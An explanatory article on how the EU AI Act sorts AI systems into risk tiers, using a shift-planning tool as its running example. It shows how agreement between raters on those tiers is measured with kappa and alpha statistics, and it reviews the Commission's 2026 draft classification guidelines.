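# Inter-rater reliability of AI risk classifications and what it means for regulation

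## How AI systems are sorted into risk tiers

AI risk classification sorts AI systems into categories that carry different duties. For example, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 places almost no obligations on a program that schedules a shop's staff based only on how many customers come in at each hour. If the program also uses the employees' own characteristics, such as punctuality, it may be a high-risk system, which the Act permits but subjects to its heaviest duties. The two versions can share most of their code and look identical on the manager's screen.

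Such a category is called a risk tier, and it determines the companies' legal duties. The company that develops the high-risk version and places it on the market (the provider) must run a risk management system, train on data that meet set quality criteria, write technical documentation and build in human oversight. The shop that uses the program (the deployer) has duties too. For the customer-flow version, little remains beyond a general duty on both companies to support their staff's knowledge of AI, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, made that duty lighter. Gil Gasiola's *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025) describes what happens when a provider chooses the wrong tier. Choosing a tier that is too low (under-classification) leaves the risk unaddressed and exposes the provider to liability and fines. If the tier is too high (over-classification), the provider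 spends money complying with rules that don't apply to its product.

A rater is any person, panel or program that assigns an AI system to a risk tier, such as the provider's lawyer, a government inspector or an online questionnaire that ends in a label. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters give the same system the same label. Validity is whether the label is correct. If five lawyers read the shift planner's brochure, all overlook the line about punctuality scores and all classify the program as not high-risk, their ratings are perfectly reliable but wrong. Raters can also disagree without making a mistake when a system is a borderline case, meaning one that competent raters could reasonably place in more than one tier.

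### Scope and prohibited practices

Classification under the AI Act follows a fixed order. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) turns that order into a chain of questions for a web tool that lets engineers and managers classify their own systems. The chain starts with scope, including whether the provider offers the system in the EU, people there use its outputs, or it affects people there. The other scope questions are whether an exclusion applies, such as the one for military use, and whether the program is an AI system at all, meaning that it infers its responses with some autonomy instead of only following fixed rules.

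A spreadsheet that puts three people on the tills every Saturday fails that last test and falls outside the Act. A planner that searches thousands of possible rotas for the best one is harder to classify. The 2026 amendment lists technology codes for the bodies that inspect high-risk systems, and one code covers AI systems based on search and optimisation, so the method does not by itself take a planner out of scope. Gasiola notes that the Act's definition of AI is broad and covers many applications that threaten nobody. The tiers are meant to keep the burden on those applications small.

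Next come the practices that Article 5 bans outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
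- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating sexual imagery of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth came with the amendment and took effect on 2 December 2026.

A provider could not lawfully sell a shift planner that read employees' moods from their faces to decide who should serve customers, because emotion recognition at work is banned. The bans have exceptions, but a system that qualifies for one usually moves down one tier and is still regulated. Emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons, for example, is lawful but high-risk.

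A provider breaks the ninth ban by building a system for the purpose of making such images. A provider also breaks it if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against them. The second test is unusual because raters have to judge the quality of the engineering, which they can't do from a statement of purpose.

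### The two routes to high risk

A system that Article 5 does not prohibit can be high-risk in two ways under Article 6. First, it is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU product safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

The amendment changed this route because, according to the European Union's own recitals, the old definition of a safety component was not clear enough for providers to determine whether their systems met it, and it risked covering too many systems. Under the new text, a component that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance optimisation or similar ends is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This removes some doubtful cases, but raters now have to judge what would happen if the component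 failed. The EU also removed machinery from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk requirements, and machinery law is to include equivalent requirements by August 2028.

A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies, has to match one of the listed uses, not just fall within one of the areas. Software for booking desks, for example, relates to employment in the ordinary sense but matches none of the listed uses.

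Whether the shift planner is high-risk depends on point 4(b). In the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, this point covers systems meant "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", as well as systems that monitor and evaluate workers or make decisions affecting the terms of their work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, describe a very similar system and classify it as high-risk. A retailer's scheduler uses punctuality, no-shows, declined shifts and customer ratings to rank the workers for each slot, and gives the most important shifts to those ranked highest. Lower-ranked workers may get fewer shifts and lower variable pay. A system that allocates work by the availability employees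 have entered themselves, or by a forklift permit that the job requires, falls outside point 4(b) because its criteria are neutral and external to the person.

Customer flow is not among the Commission's examples, but it fits the same description. However, the Commission also reads the "terms" of a working relationship to include a significant change to regular working hours, and a planner that follows customer numbers from week to week could cause such a change without using any personal trait. A careful lawyer might call the planner high-risk on that ground. A client briefing from the law firm Faegre Drinker, *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, goes further and includes shift-scheduling algorithms as a group among the tools that the Commission treats as presumptively high-risk, which is broader than the Commission's own examples. One sentence in a briefing doesn't measure how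 often professionals disagree, but it shows that two professional readings of the same guidance can differ on a product as ordinary as a shift planner.

On the Commission's reading, having a manager sign off on every rota does not take a system out of Annex III, because the sign-off does not change what the system is for. Human involvement can matter only at the next step of the classification.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

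Under Article 6(3), a system that matches a use in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision (European Commission, *Article 6*). According to the Commission's draft reading, the system must meet at least one of four conditions, the provider must interpret those conditions narrowly, and there is no separate assessment of risk. The examples in the table are the Commission's.

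| Condition | A system that meets it | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It performs a narrow procedural task | Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications, or marking documents as more or less useful |
| (b) It improves the result of finished human work | A writing assistant that polishes a manager's completed promotion report | Producing a substantially different result |
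| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | A tool that finds where officials' completed benefit checks depart from earlier practice | Proposing outcomes in live cases, or replacing the officials' assessment without proper human review |
| (d) It prepares for an assessment | A tool that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision or evaluating the individual case |

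Some of the distinctions are very fine. A chatbot that tells a benefits officer facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, can use the exemption, but one that answers the officer's legal questions about the application cannot, because its answers materially influence the decision. One product could easily do both in a single conversation. The Commission treats connected modules as one system, so if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, none of them can use the exemption, even a module that would have qualified alone.

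A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, whatever its task. The term "profiling" comes from EU data protection law and means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Predicting which people will turn up late is profiling, but grouping them by age or height is not necessarily. The Commission describes a tool that compares recruiters' decisions with past patterns, which could fit condition (c), but the tool also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it stays high-risk. The punctuality-based shift planner cannot use the exemption either, because it scores employees' behaviour.

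### Transparency duties and the pyramid

The last step is Article 50, on transparency, which has generally applied since August 2026. The questions in Schnitzer and colleagues' tool are whether the system interacts directly with people, whether it can generate synthetic text, sound, images or video, and whether it recognises emotions or categorises people by biometric data. A yes to any of these adds disclosure duties, regardless of the results of the earlier steps. If the punctuality-based planner has a chat window where employees can ask to swap shifts, its provider must make sure employees know they are dealing with a machine, in addition to meeting the full set of high-risk duties.

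The best-known picture of the Act is the pyramid on the European Commission's website, which has four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. The transparency duties make up the "limited" level. The planner with the chat window belongs on two levels, but the pyramid allows only one. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore let their tool return both labels for the same system. Gil Gasiola would remove the limited-risk level because transparency duties apply alongside the tiers. He would add a level for systems that use the Article 6(3) exemption, since their providers have paperwork that providers of ordinary minimal-risk systems do not.

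Anyone measuring agreement between raters first has to decide whether a system can belong to more than one tier. If one rater marks a planner with a chat feature "high" and another marks it "limited", a simple count records a disagreement, even though the duties of both tiers apply.

### Who sorts, and from when

The provider makes the first classification itself, before the system reaches the market, and no authority approves the tier in advance. A provider who relies on the exemption must document the assessment. According to the European Commission's draft, the document should state the system's intended purpose, why it matches Annex III, which condition exempts it, and why it does no profiling.

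Deployers may also have to classify systems. If a shop buys the customer-flow planner and feeds it punctuality records to rank staff, it changes the system's intended purpose. If that change makes the system high-risk, the shop takes over the provider's obligations.

After a provider classifies its system, national market surveillance authorities may re-examine the classification, order the provider to make the system comply, and fine it if they find that it chose the lower tier to get around the rules. Since the amendment, the Commission's AI Office, instead of national authorities, supervises most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. The planner could thus be reviewed by a compliance officer in one country, an inspector in another and an official in Brussels. The European Union's recitals name "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across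 member states as a risk that timely guidance and standards should reduce.

As datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines are not binding. Until the Court rules on a disputed use, there is no settled answer to check a label against, so calling the label valid amounts to predicting what the judges would decide.

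Article 6 and the duties that depend on it were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. As of December 2026, no provider has had to make a binding classification under Article 6, so what is known about agreement between raters comes from studies rather than enforcement.

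The amendment also shortened the public record of exempted systems. A provider who concludes under Article 6(3) that its system is not high-risk must still register it in an EU database, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 49* page. Each entry now consists of contact details, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, the condition the provider relies on, and whether the system is on the market, according to the Commission's *Annex VIII* page. The amendment removed the 2024 text's requirements for a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system was available.

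Outsiders such as journalists or trade unions will therefore be able to see that a provider claims the "preparatory task" condition, but not why. The provider keeps its reasoning on file, and national authorities can request it. For systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the entry goes into a non-public section of the database and omits even the condition.

The EU did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the registration duty, so on a literal reading the duty has applied since August 2026, sixteen months before the exemption it refers to. But a provider can hardly conclude that its system is exempt under a rule that does not yet apply, so few providers are likely to register until the exemption takes effect.

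### Capability thresholds

Rules sort both uses and models into tiers. According to the European Parliament's summary, the AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, with the computing power used in training as a first indicator. General-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, have no single intended purpose that a rater could use to assign a tier.

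Several leading developers of such models also define tiers in their own safety frameworks. These tiers are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company commits itself to stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Company staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, rate the models using test results and expert judgement about what those results mean. These raters may all agree and still be wrong, because whether a model can help make a weapon is a fact about the model, whereas the intended purpose of a shift planner is largely what its provider declares it to be.

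## How agreement between raters is measured

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two raters label the same way. If two lawyers each sort the same 100 AI systems as high-risk or not high-risk and give 80 of them the same label, their raw agreement is 80%. Some of those matches would be expected by chance. Two people who choose labels by tossing coins agree about half the time. Two people who label at random but call 90% of the systems not high-risk agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), which is higher than the lawyers' agreement.

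The number of tiers also affects how much a percentage of agreement means. Two people who choose at random among four tiers, using each equally often, agree 25% of the time, so 80% agreement is harder to reach on four tiers than on a yes-or-no question. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that 0% agreement does not mark the absence of reliability, because raters who work independently would almost never disagree about everything.

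Statisticians therefore correct for chance agreement. They have proposed dozens of ways to do this, and Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are among the most widely used.

### Cohen's kappa and the problem of rare tiers

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced his kappa in 1960 for two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of systems on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Multiplying the two raters' rates of using each label and adding up the products gives $p_e$. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

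The table shows two ways the lawyers could agree on 80 of 100 systems. In both, each lawyer is the stricter one on 10 of the 20 disputed systems.

| | High-risk is fairly common | High-risk is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say high-risk | 20 | 2 |
| Both say not high-risk | 60 | 78 |
| Only the first lawyer says high-risk | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second lawyer says high-risk | 10 | 10 |
| Each lawyer's total of high-risk labels | 30 | 12 |

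In the first case, each lawyer calls 30% of the systems high-risk and 70% not:

$$p_e = 0.30 \times 0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.70 = 0.58 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.52$$

In the second case, the shares are 12% and 88%:

$$p_e = 0.12 \times 0.12 + 0.88 \times 0.88 = 0.789 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.789}{1 - 0.789} = 0.05$$

The lawyers disagreed about the same number of systems in both cases, so the drop from 0.52 to 0.05 does not mean they were more careless in the second. When one lawyer labeled a system "not high-risk", the other agreed 86% of the time in the first case and 89% in the second.

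The lawyers agree much less about which systems are high-risk in the second case than in the first. When one lawyer calls a system high-risk, the other agrees 20 times out of 30 in the first case, but only 2 times out of 12 in the second. In the second case, a provider whose first lawyer calls its system high-risk would have a five-in-six chance that the other lawyer disagrees. Since the heavy duties depend on that label, the low kappa points to a real problem that can't be seen from the 80% agreement alone.

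The same thing happens with real raters. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary eye specialists who examined 60 dogs and judged whether each was fit for breeding. On the left eyes they agreed in 53 cases, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. When the researchers changed the data to make passes and failures about equally common, while keeping the number of disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

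They recommend reporting agreement on each label separately alongside kappa. For the high-risk label, the formula is $2a/(2a+b+c)$, where $a$ is the number of systems that both raters call high-risk, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of systems that only the first or only the second rater calls high-risk. The lawyers' figure falls from 67% to 17%. For the dogs, agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on failures.

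Some statisticians think kappa overcorrects for chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports that the statistician Kilem Gwet objects to estimating chance agreement from how often raters use each label. The objection has some merit here. Lawyers who call 88% of systems not high-risk may do so because 88% plainly aren't, in which case few of their matches are luck. Under Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, estimated chance agreement is lowest when one label dominates, whereas under kappa it is highest. For the two lawyers, AC1 rises from 0.66 to 0.75 while kappa falls almost to zero.

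The gap can be just as wide in practice. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how people and language models grade answers, annotators answered yes to one of the questions in only 11.8% of cases. Those same responses gave a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, likewise found raw agreement above 90% but an alpha near zero.

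AC1 is a poor choice as the only measure of agreement on a tier that carries duties, because it can be 0.75 when two lawyers agree on just 2 of the 22 systems that either of them called high-risk. Kappa alone can also mislead, because it depends on the sample. If researchers hand-pick systems so that half are high-risk, the same lawyers with the same skill will usually get a higher kappa than on a typical mix of products. Hayes and Krippendorff therefore ask for a random sample of the cases that the raters would face in practice.

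### More than two raters

Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to any fixed number of raters in 1971. Let $N$ be the number of systems, $n$ the number of raters and $n_{ij}$ the number of raters who put system $i$ in tier $j$. The agreement on one system is the share of pairs of raters who chose the same tier:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

If three of five lawyers call a system high-risk and two do not, then $P_i$ is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 0.4. A three-to-two majority thus means that most pairs of lawyers disagree. The average of $P_i$ over all systems, $\bar{P}$, takes the place of $p_o$. Chance agreement comes from the pooled share of each tier among all the ratings:

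$$p_j = \frac{1}{Nn} \sum_i n_{ij} \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2 \qquad \kappa_F = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from all raters' labels pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses how often each rater chooses each label. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa is therefore not quite an extension of Cohen's to more raters. The difference matters when one rater is consistently stricter. Suppose the first lawyer chose high-risk for all 20 disputed systems in the rare case, giving her 22 high-risk labels and her colleague 2. Cohen's kappa rises from 0.05 to 0.13, although the two lawyers now differ systematically, while Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.05. Hayes and Krippendorff reject Cohen's kappa as a measure of reliability largely for this reason. The objection is serious in regulation because a common rule is supposed to prevent inspectors from being strict in one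 country and lenient in another.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines them as

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \sum_k o_{ck}\,\delta^2_{ck} \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c \sum_k n_c n_k\,\delta^2_{ck}$$

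In these formulas, $n$ is the number of ratings, not of raters, and $n_c$ is the number of ratings with label $c$. The term $o_{ck}$ counts how often different raters gave the same system labels $c$ and $k$. If $m$ raters judged a system, each ordered pair of their ratings counts as $1/(m-1)$, so that a system with many raters doesn't dominate the total. The term $\delta^2_{ck}$ is the penalty for confusing $c$ with $k$. For unordered labels, it is 0 if $c$ and $k$ match and 1 if they differ.

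With two raters and two labels, all this shrinks to one line. The lawyers produced 200 ratings and 20 disagreements. In the first case, 60 ratings were high-risk and 140 were not:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(200-1) \times 20}{60 \times 140} = 0.53$$

In the rare case, the denominator is 24 × 176 and alpha is 0.06. Both alpha values are very close to kappa. They differ slightly because alpha adjusts for sample size.

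Alpha's practical advantage is that raters may skip systems. A system that three of five lawyers rated still counts, while a system with only one rating drops out because there is nothing to compare it with. Fleiss' kappa requires a full set of ratings for each system, so researchers have to discard any system that a rater skipped. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, deleted half of the ratings at random in three simulated datasets. Alpha stayed within 1% of its true value, and Fleiss' kappa came out about a quarter too low. With complete data and unordered labels, the two measures gave practically the same results.

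### Treating tiers as ordered

Kappa in its basic form counts every disagreement equally. If one lawyer classifies a system as prohibited and another as minimal-risk, their disagreement counts the same as one between limited and minimal risk. Because the AI Act's tiers are ordered, this leaves out information about how far apart the two ratings are.

In a hypothetical example, two pairs of lawyers sort 100 systems into the four levels of the pyramid. The lawyers in each pair agree with each other on 80 systems: 40 minimal, 10 limited, 25 high and 5 prohibited. The two pairs differ only in how their members disagree about the other 20.

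| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ten disputed systems | Minimal or limited | Minimal or prohibited |
| Ten more disputed systems | High or prohibited | Limited or high |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Alpha, tiers unordered | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Alpha, tiers ordered | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The pairs of lawyers have the same unordered score but different ordered scores, because Krippendorff's ordinal version takes into account how far apart the tiers are. The distance between two tiers is the number of ratings in the tiers between them, plus half of the ratings in the two tiers themselves, and this total is then squared. Each pair of lawyers used minimal 90 times, limited 30, high 60 and prohibited 20. Before squaring, the distance from minimal to prohibited is therefore 45 + 30 + 60 + 10 = 145, and the distance from minimal to limited is 45 + 15 = 60. After squaring, a disagreement between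 minimal and prohibited counts almost six times as much as one between minimal and limited.

Under this method, the distance from high to prohibited is only 40, because lawyers used those two tiers less often. Confusing them counts for less than half as much as confusing minimal with limited, although the distinction between high and prohibited decides whether a company may sell its product. Weighted kappa, a variant of Cohen's measure, lets researchers set the penalty for each confusion themselves. The score then depends on how serious they think each mistake is, so they should set the penalties before they see the ratings.

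Raters who disagree often choose adjacent classes. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed how two neurologists sorted 149 patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for only 43% of the patients but, according to the paper's counts, were at most one class apart for 86%. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated newspaper articles on a four-step scale. Alpha was 0.48 when the steps were treated as unordered and 0.76 when they were treated as ordered, so readers need to know which version a study used to interpret its score.

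Ordering the tiers also assumes that each system belongs to only one. If a system belongs to two, raters would have to record only the higher tier or answer the transparency question separately.

### Two yardsticks

Landis and Koch also supplied the most common vocabulary for these scores. Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter.

| Score | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Inadequate |
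| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Inadequate |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Inadequate |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Inadequate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Inadequate below 0.667, tentative conclusions only above it |
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | Reliable |

A score of 0.44 is therefore "moderate" on one scale and well short of usable on the other. It is "fair to good" on a third scale, which *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography* attributes to Fleiss. If two lawyers each call 30% of systems high-risk, a score of 0.44 means they disagree on 23 or 24 systems in every 100.

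Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their multiple sclerosis example. Krippendorff asked instead whether other people can safely rely on the data. According to *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022), he described 0.667 as the "lowest conceivable limit". Laboratories that check newborns' blood samples have the same concern, and *Inter-rater reliability assessment for the new-born screening quality assurance* describes staff who look for the cause whenever alpha falls below 0.80. Other people also rely on risk tiers, so Krippendorff's question is the more relevant one, but nobody derived either scale from the consequences of misclassifying an AI system.

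The choice of scale can decide whether a study's agreement counts as adequate. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) had four raters sort 87 requirements of the AI Act by whether they address a process, a document or a risk specific to AI. Fleiss' kappa was 0.69 overall and 0.61 for the AI-risk category, on which the study's main questions depend. The researchers had adopted Landis and Koch's "substantial" as their standard, which 0.61 just meets, but it falls below Krippendorff's minimum.

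Any fixed cut-off also becomes harder to reach as a tier gets rarer. Two lawyers who each call 30% of systems high-risk must agree on 86% of all systems to score 0.667. If they each call only 12% high-risk, they must agree on 93%.

### Small samples, similar raters and unclear answers

Studies with few cases give imprecise scores. Even with 100 systems rated, a standard approximation gives the lawyers' kappa of 0.52 a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.71, or from "fair" to "substantial". The interval for the dogs' left eyes ran from −0.02 to 0.38. Zapf and colleagues recommend computing such intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the rated cases and calculating the score for each. This accounts for chance in which systems the researchers picked but not in which raters they recruited, which may be the larger source of uncertainty when there are only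 three or five raters.

Rarely used risk tiers require larger samples. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide from the text-analysis software company ATLAS.ti, gives a rule of thumb that the sample should be large enough for chance alone to produce five agreements on each label. That takes about 350 systems if each rater uses a label 12% of the time, but 12,500 if each uses it 2% of the time, as might happen with prohibited practices.

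A high score from a large sample can still be misleading if the raters are too alike. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that agreement is deceptively high when researchers choose raters who know each other well or have a stake in the result, or let them settle doubts by discussion. The four raters in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues belonged to the same institution and had similar backgrounds in AI engineering and research. They had also revised their instructions together after practising on 21 of the 87 requirements. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the agreement demonstrates consistency but not a correct reading of the law. Measuring correctness would require a trusted set of answers, which does not yet exist for disputed uses under the AI Act.

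Agreement is also harder to measure when a rater cannot tell which category applies. When five experts in the study by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues judged a medical imaging tool, three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell. If the fifth answer counts as missing, three of the six remaining pairs of experts agree, or 50%. If "cannot tell" counts as a separate label, three of ten pairs agree, or 30%. The second method treats the undecided expert as disagreeing with all four colleagues, when she may only think that the description lacks a necessary fact. "Cannot tell" also has no sensible place in the order of risk tiers.

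Treating the answer as missing is fairer to that expert, but it has its own bias. Alpha performed well in the simulations by Zapf and colleagues because they deleted ratings at random, and people don't say "unclear" at random. A lawyer who answers "unclear" for the ten hardest systems can raise the whole group's alpha, so a study needs to report how many such answers it received and on which systems.

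## Keeping the tiers with clearer rules or expert procedure

When two lawyers put the same shift planner in different tiers, lawmakers who want to keep the tiers can rewrite or explain the rule until both lawyers read it the same way, or they can decide whose answer counts. The European Union is doing some of both, but so far it has put much more work into explaining the rule.

### Disagreement as a fault in the text

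A provider has to choose a tier before anyone else looks at the system. Gil Gasiola argues that if the criteria are vague, the provider must either follow the stricter rules to be safe or risk breaking the law. He thinks the AI Act lacks the clarity that a tiered law needs, partly because it explicitly defines only the high-risk tier and leaves readers to work out the others.

On this view, competent lawyers disagree mostly because they fill the same gap in the rules in different ways, and they would stop if someone filled it for them. The EU followed this reasoning when it narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software for tuning a lift's motor does not qualify merely because lifts are subject to safety law.

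Explaining a rule also takes little work compared with replacing it. Companies and authorities keep the tiers they have been preparing for, and a small firm without a legal department can look for an example that resembles its own product. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III is likely to stay as it is for now. In a review published on 22 May 2026, the Commission found no immediate need to change it, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum think tank.

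### The Commission's draft guidelines

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published the most ambitious attempt to explain the high-risk tier, a set of draft guidelines in three parts. One part is the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026), another deals with products under Annex I, and the longest, at almost 150 pages, goes through the eight areas of Annex III use by use. The Commission wrote the guidelines so that providers, deployers and market surveillance authorities would all apply Article 6 in the same way.

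National governments contributed to the draft through the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which the Commission plans to consult again before adopting the final text. The public consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than planned.

The Commission appears not to have published the final Article 6 guidelines by early December 2026, and sources differ on when it will. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised them by the end of 2026. FPF gives 1 August 2027 as the new legal deadline. But the amendment's recitals give that date for different guidelines, on how the Act's requirements fit with product safety law, so it may not apply to the Article 6 guidelines.

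Two job-search tools in the European Commission's draft could use identical matching software but are classified differently because their intended purposes differ. One ranks vacancies for a jobseeker according to her skills and expectations, and shows the ranking only to her. The Commission places this tool outside Annex III because she starts and manages it, and the employer has no control over it. The other is an employment agency's tool that suggests vacancies to jobseekers or ranks candidates for employers, and it is high-risk.

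A rater could tell these tools apart by reading their sales brochures, but not from the code alone. Reading the brochures should help raters agree, as long as the vendors wrote them candidly.

As with the shift planner, adding a human rarely changes the tier. For decisions about workers, the Commission includes cases in which a manager formally decides but relies heavily on the system's output. Under the Article 6(3) exemption, human involvement may help show that the software's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work, but a provider cannot qualify just by telling customers to keep a human in the loop.

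The standard for human review is highest for tools that compare finished decisions with past ones, where the review must be "meaningful and comprehensive". The tool must flag each discrepancy and give information about it, and the reviewer must go back to the elements behind the original decision.

The draft also separates exemption conditions that are easy to confuse. Preparatory work must come before an assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can happen during it. A tool that "improves" finished work may correct or clarify it, but may not change the rights or economic position of the person concerned. The Commission argues that the legislature deliberately chose "improve" over "review" for this reason.

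For recruitment alone, the Commission classifies twenty example tools. Nine are high-risk, six fall outside Annex III, and five match a listed use but qualify for the exemption. A program that checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register is exempt, while one that combines an applicant's employment history, finances and online activity into a risk score is high-risk. Raters should have little to disagree about when classifying any of these twenty tools.

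### Following a job-description generator through the draft

Many real products will resemble an example without matching it. One is a program that writes job descriptions from the tasks and required qualifications a recruiter enters.

The rater first has to decide whether the program is meant for "recruitment or selection" under point 4(a) of Annex III. According to the European Commission, that depends on whether such tools affect people's career prospects in substance. The Commission has reason to be cautious, because a job description can strongly influence who gets the job, and one that draws on past hiring can repeat past discrimination. Two careful raters could easily disagree about whether the program meets this test.

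Their disagreement would not change the tier, because the Commission exempts the program even if it falls under point 4(a). A human has already set the requirements, so the program performs only a narrow procedural task, and it does no profiling because it doesn't evaluate anyone. Both raters would choose "not high-risk", and a study that offered them only two labels would record agreement. They would differ only on whether the system needs a documented assessment and registration, which are not required outside Annex III.

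The Commission classifies the program as high-risk, however, if the recruiter enters only a general description of the position and the program works out the necessary qualifications itself. A version that also compares CVs with the description and recommends candidates is high-risk too.

Suppose the recruiter enters a full list of requirements and the program suggests one more, a forklift permit, which the recruiter can accept or delete. One lawyer could say that a human still sets the requirements. Another could reply that the program has generated a qualification, and that human approval alone doesn't exempt the program. None of the recruitment examples settles this. The guidance has narrowed the dispute from a whole type of product to one feature, which is progress, but the product's tier still depends on judgement.

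Examples can also cause confusion. The Commission exempts a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database because it performs a narrow procedural task. That is condition (a), but the draft cites condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks. The tier is the same under either condition, but the public register records which one a provider relies on, so two providers of the same kind of tool could list different conditions.

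The Commission can easily correct that slip in the final version. Its treatment of small businesses is a harder problem. Sole traders count as natural persons, and scoring a natural person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Yet the Commission also says that a system using only business data can score the owner of an unincorporated business without evaluating a natural person. If a self-employed plumber uses one bank account for both work and personal spending, raters could reasonably disagree about which data count as business data.

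### The Act as yes-or-no questions

Gasiola would change the form of the classification. He recasts it as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart in which every question has two possible answers and every path ends in exactly one tier. In simplified form, the questions are:

1. Does Article 5 list the practice as prohibited? If not, go to question 4.
2. Does an exception apply? If not, the practice is prohibited.
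3. Does the exception exist because the benefits outweigh a risk that is still excessive? If so, the system is high-risk. If the exception only marks off practices whose risk is not excessive, go on.
4. Is the system a product under the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and does the product need a third-party assessment? If so, it is high-risk.
5. Does the system match a use in Annex III? If not, it is minimal-risk.
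6. Does it pose a significant risk? If so, it is high-risk. If not, it belongs in a separate tier for exempted systems.

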